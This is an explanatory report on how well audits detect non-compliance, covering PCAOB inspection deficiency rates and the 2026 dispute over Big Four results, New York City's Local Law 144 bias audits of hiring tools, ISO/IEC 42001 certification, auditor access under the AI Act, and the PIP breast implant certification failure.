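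The PCAOB lists an audit in Part I.A of its report on a firm if inspectors conclude that the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. Lesser breaches of the auditing rules go in Part I.B, and breaches of the independence rules go in Part I.C. The *deficiency rate* is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. Subtracting this rate from 100 percent gives a pass rate for auditors, which was 92 percent for the Big Four in 2025.

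The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a consumer goods company. Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of its revenue samples was too small. The PCAOB found that Deloitte did not have enough evidence to know whether the prices were right, though all of them may have been.

A deficient audit is therefore different from a wrong opinion, and inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts contain an error. They see the papers the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. Of the 50 Big Four audits in Part I.A for 2024, three led to corrected figures. One EY client and one PwC client restated their accounts, and according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), a KPMG client adjusted earlier amounts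 in a later filing.

The Center for Audit Quality represents the firms that audit listed companies. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) emphasizes that there was only one restatement among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. The only restatement that the Big Four reports mention for that year was at a PwC client, and the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) describes it as unrelated to the inspection. The low number gives investors some reassurance, but it would also be low if many of the accounts contained errors that nobody went back to look for, since an inspector without access to the books is poorly placed to find them.

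Inspections also give firms time to fix problems. The PCAOB can publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control system, which form Part II of the report, only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months. Along with a batch of reports dated 30 April 2026, the PCAOB released previously withheld passages about one firm that had missed that deadline. If a report contains no published criticism of quality control, inspectors may have had none, or the firm may have fixed the problem in time.

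### Why the rate does not describe all audits

Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors picked 48 on risk criteria and 12 at random, and a "target team" that follows current topics picked the other four. Inspectors then reviewed only part of each audit, usually the parts they thought most complex or most prone to error. The PCAOB warns that the selection is not a representative sample of the firm's audits, and that the results are not necessarily comparable from year to year or between firms.

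Picking risky audits to inspect pushes the reported deficiency rate above the rate for all audits. Suppose a firm has 1,000 audits, and deficiencies affect 10 percent of the 100 risky ones and 2 percent of the other 900. The true rate is 2.8 percent, but inspectors who take three quarters of their sample from the risky group will report 8 percent. Reviewing only part of each audit pushes the reported rate down, because inspectors miss any deficiency in the parts they leave out.

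The four firms' reports give the number of deficient audits that inspectors had selected using risk criteria, so readers can separate these from the rest.

| Inspection year | All Big Four audits inspected | Picked on risk criteria | Picked in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59 of 230 deficient (26%) | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 50 of 255 deficient (20%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
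| 2025 | 20 of 256 deficient (8%) | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The last column combines random picks with the target team's picks. Only the random picks could support an estimate for all audits. There were 48 of them in 2025, and at most one was deficient. By the method used above for clean tests, one deficient audit in 48 is compatible with a true deficiency rate of up to about 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The PCAOB could narrow that range only by picking more audits at random, which would leave fewer inspections for the audits most likely to have problems.

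Results vary widely between kinds of auditor. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent a year earlier. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026), a bulletin from a law firm that advises auditors, gives the sample as 103 audits by 61 firms. These figures come from a separate programme with its own annual report, so they are not directly comparable with the Part I.A rates. They show that auditors can keep issuing opinions in a field where inspectors find faults in most of the audits they examine.

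### The 2026 dispute over the Big Four's results

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports on the six largest firms. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024, and 8 percent in 2025. EY's rate dropped the most, from 28 to 5 percent. The firm attributed this to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

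George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, doubted that better auditing could explain such a large fall. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he asked whether the regulator had become more lenient instead. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. In 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision.

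#### The statistical argument

Kramer first rules out luck, putting the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000 and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. A standard comparison of two proportions, using the published counts, gives odds of the same order of magnitude. Strictly, these are the odds of seeing an improvement at least this large if nothing had changed. They also assume that the two years' audits are like random draws from comparable groups, but the audits were picked for risk. Kramer singled out EY because it had improved the most of the four, which makes its result look a little more surprising than it is. Even with these caveats, chance is not a plausible explanation.

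He then argues that the fall is too steep to be an ordinary improvement. Extending the trend from 2022 gives a rate of 17 percent for 2025, and leaving out 2022 gives 14 percent. This part of his case is weaker, because a line through two or three points is a poor forecast. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021 (Thomson Reuters, 2025), so it more than doubled from 2020 to 2022, and a rapid fall may be possible too. The 2025 rate is only four points below the 2020 rate.

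The reports give little sign that the inspectors changed what they looked at, which could also have lowered the rate. In both years they picked 48 audits at each Big Four firm on risk criteria and 12 at random, and they reviewed revenue more often than any other area. The number of audits deficient in that area fell from 20 of 179 to 8 of 185. The inspectors could still have chosen easier clients within the risky group, or applied a more lenient standard to the same kind of evidence.

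#### Report dates and the new board

The dates on the reports are Kramer's main evidence of intervention. The previous year's reports on the Big Four were all dated the same day in February 2025, and the PCAOB published them that March. The new reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July.

A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the PCAOB's board and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. Kramer thinks the dates are staggered most likely because some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. SEC review seems less likely to him because the PCAOB would normally have posted a redacted version in the meantime, and none appeared. He quotes a July 2026 memo in which a law firm told auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings. He points out that the PCAOB's chair and the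 SEC's chief accountant both came from EY, and that neither body had said whether they recused themselves from EY's case. The process is confidential, and he acknowledges that his account is speculative.

Such challenges can succeed. The PCAOB changed one earlier inspection report in 2026 after an SEC decision, although its announcement did not describe the change. But challenges would explain the whole fall only if they had led the board to remove about 30 audits from Part I.A. At the 2024 rate, 50 of the 256 audits inspected in 2025 would have been deficient, and the reports list 20. Deloitte's rate was also 5 percent, and its report was among the first to be ready.

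A bigger problem for this explanation is that the first good news came months before the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. In September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said that preliminary results for the six largest firms showed fewer serious deficiencies than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). A week later EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025).

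EY's forecast of a rate below 10 percent meant at most six deficient audits out of the 64 inspected. EY ended with three, down from 18 the year before. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had told EY by then, the new board could have removed only about three audits from the deficient count, which fell by 15. This is not proof, because EY may have left out findings it expected to overturn, but late intervention is unlikely to account for most of the fall.

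#### Budgets, staff and enforcement

Leniency could have begun earlier, during the inspections. Erica Williams, the PCAOB chair who had pressed firms to lower their rates, left in July 2025. That year the PCAOB brought 28 enforcement actions over audits before she left and five afterwards, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research. Almost all of the year's $17.6 million in fines came from the first 28. Inspectors who noticed the change may have become more reluctant to write up borderline cases.

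Evidence that resource cuts affected the PCAOB's 2025 inspections is limited. The PCAOB's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4 percent below 2025's, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). Thomson Reuters reported that headcount was due to fall from 864 in December 2025 to 817 a year later. Both cuts came after the 2025 inspections. Spending in 2025 was about 6 percent under budget, and the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and 780 audits that year, compared with the 171 firms and more than 800 audits that the PCAOB (2025) reported for 2024. The number of Big Four audits inspected did not fall, but no one outside the PCAOB knows whether inspectors spent fewer hours on each.

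The auditors did most of the work inspected in 2025 before any of this happened. The inspections covered audits of financial years that generally ended in 2024, when Williams was still chair and the firms had good reason to expect strict inspections. If weaker oversight makes auditors careless, the effect should appear in later years.

#### Results for other firms

In October 2026, the PCAOB's staff published results for all inspected firms. The table gives the deficiency rates from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

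| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

Smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year improved slightly more in proportion than the largest firms, which counts against Kramer's suspicion that the PCAOB favoured the largest and most influential firms. The firms inspected every three years are a different group each time, so their figures are harder to compare. The deficiency rate for foreign members of the global networks rose by two points, which counts against general leniency as an explanation for the falls in the US, because leniency should have lowered both rates.

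Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a 2025 survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, in which findings rose by one percent over 2024. The rise is also awkward for the firms, because if new technology and methods had improved auditing throughout their global networks, some of the benefit should have appeared abroad. The Big Four's rate seems to have fallen mainly because of changes in the US, either in the firms' American practices or in how the PCAOB inspected them.

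#### The profession's reading

The CAQ presents the results as evidence of "meaningful progress". It reports a 13 percent decline at the six largest firms, but the drop from 26 to 13 percent is 13 percentage points, or half. It also warns that inspection results may not be comparable from year to year and should not serve as a ranking. Each position is reasonable on its own, but if the results are not comparable between years, the decline is weak evidence of progress.

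EY's explanation is specific. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, it includes, besides the money, wider use of AI and data analysis, more training, and a redesign of the work so that teams concentrate on the areas needing most judgement. EY also had the most room to improve, with a rate of 46 percent in 2022 according to its own audit quality report, EY (2025). The firm has published nothing that would let an outsider separate the effect of those changes from the effect of a different inspection.

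A real improvement in audits, perhaps along with more lenient judgment of borderline cases by inspectors, fits the evidence better than a cover-up by the new board. Readers can't tell from the deficiency rate how much improvement and leniency each contributed, because the rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the share of deficient audits that inspectors catch. If 25 percent of the selected audits were deficient and inspectors caught 80 percent of them, the published rate would be 20 percent. It would drop to 8 percent if the share of deficient audits fell to 10 percent, or if that share stayed at 25 percent and inspectors caught only 32 percent of them.

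Kramer suggests that the audit committees of the Big Four's clients ask the firms for the findings that appeared in the draft reports but not in the final ones, which the firms are free to share. This would settle whether the board removed findings, but not whether inspectors had proposed fewer to begin with. The PCAOB has not explained the fall. Jha reports that Logothetis said in October that the organisation was working to identify the factors behind it.

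The new board plans to focus inspections on each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today. Logothetis argues that this will show whether a firm can consistently produce good audits. It could also end the series of deficiency rates, or change it so much that later rates can't be compared with the 8 percent.

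## When the audit criteria differ from the legal requirement

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against the same rules the company had to follow, but AI auditors often work with criteria that only partly match the law. A duty not to discriminate, or to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, is too general to check directly, so a legislator, regulator or standards body has to turn it into something an auditor can measure or look up.

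An audit rule for hiring software might cover sex and race but leave out age and disability. The rule-writer must also choose a measure, such as the share of each group the software selects, and decide whose records the auditor should use. It may also set a passing threshold. These choices make audits cheaper and easier to repeat, but software that passes can still break the law in ways the criteria don't cover.

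More careful auditing cannot make up for a gap between the audit criteria and the law. Suppose 300 hiring tools break discrimination law but only 120 of them also violate the audit criteria. An auditor who catches 95 percent of those 120 will fail 114 tools, which is 38 percent of the tools that break the law.

### What a Local Law 144 audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example. When the City Council passed it in November 2021, the Associated Press reported that it would ban automated hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate by race or gender (O'Brien, 2021, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools*). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, describes a narrower requirement. In its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it tells employers to ensure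 that a bias audit has taken place and to give the required notices.

The impact ratio compares each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool selects, with the highest rate of any group. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

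Readers usually compare the ratios with the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from US federal employment guidelines. If a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard that as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

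An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can still meet the audit requirement of Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio between selection rates. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for failing to audit the tool, publish the results or give the required notices.

Some auditors and vendors give a verdict anyway. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe an auditor whose reports state whether a tool "passed" various standards, even when the reports lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool on anything. Another audit used only artificial test data and marked every result green, for "clear".

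Discrimination law applies a different standard. Under US federal law, a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes one group is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused an equally good alternative that would have excluded fewer people. A low ratio may therefore give grounds for a case without proving that the practice is unlawful. For example, a lifting test for warehouse workers could be lawful even if women passed it at 0.6 times the rate of men.

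An employer can also breach discrimination law when its tool's ratio is above 0.8. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance would almost never produce such a gap in so large a sample, so the employer might have to justify it. At a small firm that selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, and chance could easily explain the difference. Discrimination law also protects groups that the audit leaves out, such as older and disabled applicants. Another agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's discrimination law.

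Using the median to audit scoring tools creates a further mismatch, because few employers interview exactly the top half of applicants. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.85, which is above four-fifths. If an employer interviews only the top 10 percent of applicants, it interviews 11.7 percent of group A and 8.3 percent of group B, a ratio of about 0.7, which is below four-fifths.

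### What 116 published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching auditors' websites and employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and compared their list with those of other researchers. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where one audit covers one tool used for one kind of job. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, so the older results were lost unless someone had saved them. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

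Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had earlier examined a smaller collection of 13 distinct reports and found that 96 percent of their 386 ratios were above 0.8.

The two findings are compatible because one is a share of audits and the other is a share of ratios. A report in the smaller collection had about 30 ratios. If each had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, 71 percent of reports would contain at least one low ratio, though ratios within a report are not independent. Someone who wanted to advertise the law's success could cite the 96 percent, while a critic could cite the 53 percent.

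#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. The report must include the number of applicants left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without.

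Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants in group A and 180 of 400 in group B. The selection rates are 50 and 45 percent, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.90. Another 200 applicants do not state their group, and the tool selects 40 of them.

| Who the 200 unknown applicants are | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
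| Half in each group, with 20 selected from each | 220 of 500 (44%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.91 |
| All in group B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 600 (37%) | 0.73 |
| The 40 selected in A, the 160 rejected in B | 240 of 440 (55%) | 180 of 560 (32%) | 0.59 |

The last row is the worst case and is very unlikely. The third is also extreme, but the tool selected only 20 percent of the applicants whose group is unknown, far below the rate for either known group. These applicants clearly differ from the others in some way, but the published ratio of 0.90 does not reflect the difference.

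Gerchick and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the real audits. Auditors do not have to report how many of the unknown applicants a tool selected, so the researchers had to allow for anything between none and all. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants who might all belong to it, then:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

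For group B in the example, the rate could be anywhere from 180/600 to 380/600, or 30 to 63 percent. If group A's rate stays at 50 percent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. By this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both percentages show how often an audit leaves open whether a ratio is below 0.8, not how many tools are below that threshold. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for applicants whose group is unknown.

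#### Pooled data and test data

Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. The rules let an auditor pool such records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that uses data from few or none of its own applicants.

Suppose an employer's tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.60. Nine other employers of the same size use the tool with a different cutoff and together select 450 of 900 applicants in each group. When the data are pooled, the totals are 500 of 1,000 and 480 of 1,000, so each of the ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.96. A rejected applicant at the first employer would have no way to see that its own ratio is 0.60.

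The law lets applicants challenge the particular practice that excluded them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black state employees passed a written promotion test at 68 percent of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the overall result was no defence to a claim that the test discriminated.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow an audit to pool data from several employers, which may explain this, but anyone counting the reports as separate audits would count some evidence more than once.

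If there is too little historical data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16 percent of reports used test data, and in another 9 percent the researchers could not identify the kind of data. One audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so any tool would get a good result, with ratios near 1, even if it rejected every woman.

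The law requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did. Some auditors had chosen a different comparison group. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Many reports therefore give no ratio for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander or Native American applicants.

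### When a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers explain why these results do not establish that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can buy identical software and have different obligations, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company in effect decides for itself whether the law covers it.

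An employer whose audit the public cannot find may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. It may also have published the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, a term that describes what the public can know and does not imply that the employer has done something wrong.

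The 18 published audits are consistent with almost any compliance rate. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool within the law's scope, 90 percent met the publication duty. If 100 did, the rate would be 18 percent, and if all 391 did, it would be less than 5 percent. No one can calculate the compliance rate for an audit scheme without a list of who must be audited, and New York has no such list.

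Discretion may also affect which results become public. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence against it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. Suppose that 60 of 100 employers with covered tools have good ratios and 40 have poor ones. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second publish, 30 of the 34 public audits, or 88 percent, will look good, compared with 60 percent if all the employers published.

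Nobody has shown that employers withhold poor audits on this scale. The 53 percent of audits with at least one low ratio suggest that many employers publish unflattering results. Some of these employers may not have realised what the results meant, or may have had too few applicants in a group for a low ratio to concern their lawyers.

### The State Comptroller's second look

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer and auditor, examined how DCWP had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings on 2 December 2025. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

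*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected and so has an interest in how the public sees these audits.

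DCWP and the Comptroller applied the same law to the same documents and reached very different results. In DCWP's review, 31 of the 32 companies passed, or 97 percent. If the Comptroller's 17 potential problems were each at a different company, only 15 passed, or 47 percent. If the one problem DCWP found was also among those 17, DCWP detected about 6 percent of them. The last two figures are outer limits, because several problems may have been at the same company and nobody has established that any of the 17 was a violation.

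The Comptroller attributed the difference to DCWP's procedures. Staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints were a poor substitute for inspection. DCWP received only two about automated hiring tools in the period, and 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the agency. The low number could mean that employers were complying, that applicants did not know a tool had rejected them, or that the helpline had sent them elsewhere.

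The 32 companies were also unusual because DCWP took them from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Any violations by employers that had published nothing would not appear in either count. Both reviews covered only compliance with the audit law, so a company could satisfy the Comptroller on every point and still have a tool that discriminates.

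#### What the city has done since

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to research why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It also did not agree to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some.

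The refusal to search for violations matters most for any future compliance figure. An agency that waits for complaints will learn little about employers that publish nothing, the same employers whose compliance outsiders can't determine.

DCWP's capacity and leadership have changed since then. In June 2025 the agency had described its approach to the law as "education-first". Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026. In May 2026 he told the City Council that DCWP had 409 staff and authority for 561, the most in its history (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The testimony listed cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

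Stricter enforcement may follow. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. DCWP also has a new research and analytics division. In May a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency, which would take complaints and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, and more accurate ones, but a tool still could not fail an audit because none of these steps adds a threshold.

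### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Local Law 144 at least requires a numerical measurement of the tool, whereas many AI certificates concern the company's procedures. The best known is certification to ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published that standard in December 2023.

The standard specifies an *AI management system*, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and routines. A company must decide which of its activities the system covers, write an AI policy, assess risks, and assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must also carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The company states which it applies and justifies leaving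 out the others.

When a maker of CV-sorting software seeks certification, the certifier will check whether the company has a procedure for assessing the software's effects on applicants, whether staff followed it, and whether managers acted on the results. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or impact ratio. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that withdraws any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 and one that accepts 0.6 with a written explanation could both earn the certificate.

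The company also chooses what the certificate covers. This may be one division or one group of services, and a customer who sees only the logo may assume the certificate covers everything the company sells.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds rules specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how a certifier should work out how long an audit will take. Under the general standard, the certifier first reviews documents and readiness, then examines how the management system works in practice. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the certificate is due for renewal after three years.

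Under the general standard, a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that suggests the product conforms to anything. A note in the standard states that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The certifier considers whether the management system can help the company meet its legal obligations, but does not decide whether the company has met them.

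Better certifiers will catch more companies that don't follow their own procedures. This would raise the detection rate for breaches of ISO/IEC 42001 and make certificates agree more closely with the results of a re-audit against the same standard. It would not change what the standard requires, so ISO/IEC 42006 can improve a certificate's criterion validity as a measure of good management but can't make it a measure of legal compliance.

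A pass rate for these certificates would also include companies that passed only after fixing problems, because a certifier that finds a major failure to meet the standard must see it corrected before issuing a certificate. Companies that persist will usually pass in the end, as listed companies do with audits of their accounts. The certificate also doesn't bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards.

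### The case for checking procedures

Procedural criteria have advantages. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a company tested its software before release and recorded the results. They are less likely to agree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the conflicting expert ratings in AIReg-Bench suggest. A criterion that auditors apply consistently gives companies a clear target and makes lenient auditors easier to detect.

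Procedures can also help people find faults they would otherwise miss. An employer that has never compared its selection rates for different groups cannot know that it has a problem, and Local Law 144 requires it to commission that comparison. Publishing audit reports is useful even without a threshold. Gerchick and colleagues could identify low ratios, missing applicants and random test data only because the law required employers to post their reports.

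A threshold would have its own drawbacks. If a ratio of 0.79 meant a ban and 0.81 meant approval, employers would have strong reasons to choose the data, period or pool of other employers that produced 0.81. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on this danger, called "discrimination-hacking". The four-fifths rule would also be a poor strict limit because it ignores sample size and whether the employer has a good reason for the difference.

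The defence relies on weak evidence that procedures improve results. Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with poor ratios and vendors to improve their tools in response, but few applicants would find reports that a research team spent hundreds of hours locating. Similar doubts apply to management systems. Companies may seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification because they already have good procedures, so certified companies could have safer products even if certification changed nothing.

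Researchers could test the defence by tracking the same tools before and after their makers adopted the procedures, and comparing them with tools whose makers did not. In New York, this would require selection rates from before July 2023 and from employers that have published no audit, but the law does not make either set of rates public.

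## What the auditor is allowed to see and test

Criteria that match the law are of little use if the auditor can't examine the faulty part of the system. Suppose CV-sorting software rejects applicants who took parental leave. An auditor who reads only the maker's risk plan will probably miss this, but one who can submit invented CVs to the software could find it in an afternoon.

A detection rate is therefore the product of two numbers:

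detection rate = v × q

Here v is the share of non-compliant systems whose fault leaves a trace in the material the auditor can examine, and q is the share of those visible faults that the auditor finds. More careful auditing raises only q, so it can't make up for missing access or a gap in the criteria.

### Levels of access

An auditor with *documents only* reads what the maker has written, such as its risk plan and its own test results. With *queries*, the auditor can submit inputs to the system and see the outputs, which researchers call black-box access. *Model internals* are the numbers the model learned in training and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *Training data* are the examples the system learned from, such as ten years of decisions by managers who preferred men. *Staff and logs* show what happens in practice, such as whether recruiters ever overrule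 the software.

Auditors don't always get different kinds of access in the same order. In New York, a bias auditor often has records of a tool's past decisions but can't query the tool.

The table uses the same 1,000 systems as before, 300 of which break the law. Its figures are based on the assumption that auditors find 90 percent of the faults they can see and pass 95 percent of compliant systems. The number of faults visible at each level is invented.

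| Auditor has access to | Violators with a visible fault | Detection rate | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 30% | 76% |
| Documents and queries | 190 | 57% | 84% |
| The above and model internals | 220 | 66% | 87% |
| The above and training data | 270 | 81% | 92% |
| The above and staff and logs | 300 | 90% | 96% |

The auditors in the first row are as skilled as those in the last.

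Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body that assesses technical documentation gets full access to the training, validation and test data, and it can run its own tests if the maker's tests are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it makes a reasoned request after other reasonable means have failed. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises.

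For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues tie access to their four assurance levels. The first level reflects the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

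### Passes based on documents

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was its notified body from 1997 and approved its quality system. PIP's technical file specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and June 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or inspected the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. Reading the technical file more closely would not have helped TÜV Rheinland, because PIP was mostly making a different product from the one the file described.

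Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

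Regulators had already begun to widen the certifier's access. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits to makers of medical devices at least every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required these visits at least once every five years and told notified bodies to test samples of the devices. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and access to the maker's premises but does not mention unannounced visits. Makers of biometric systems may therefore have time to prepare for audits.

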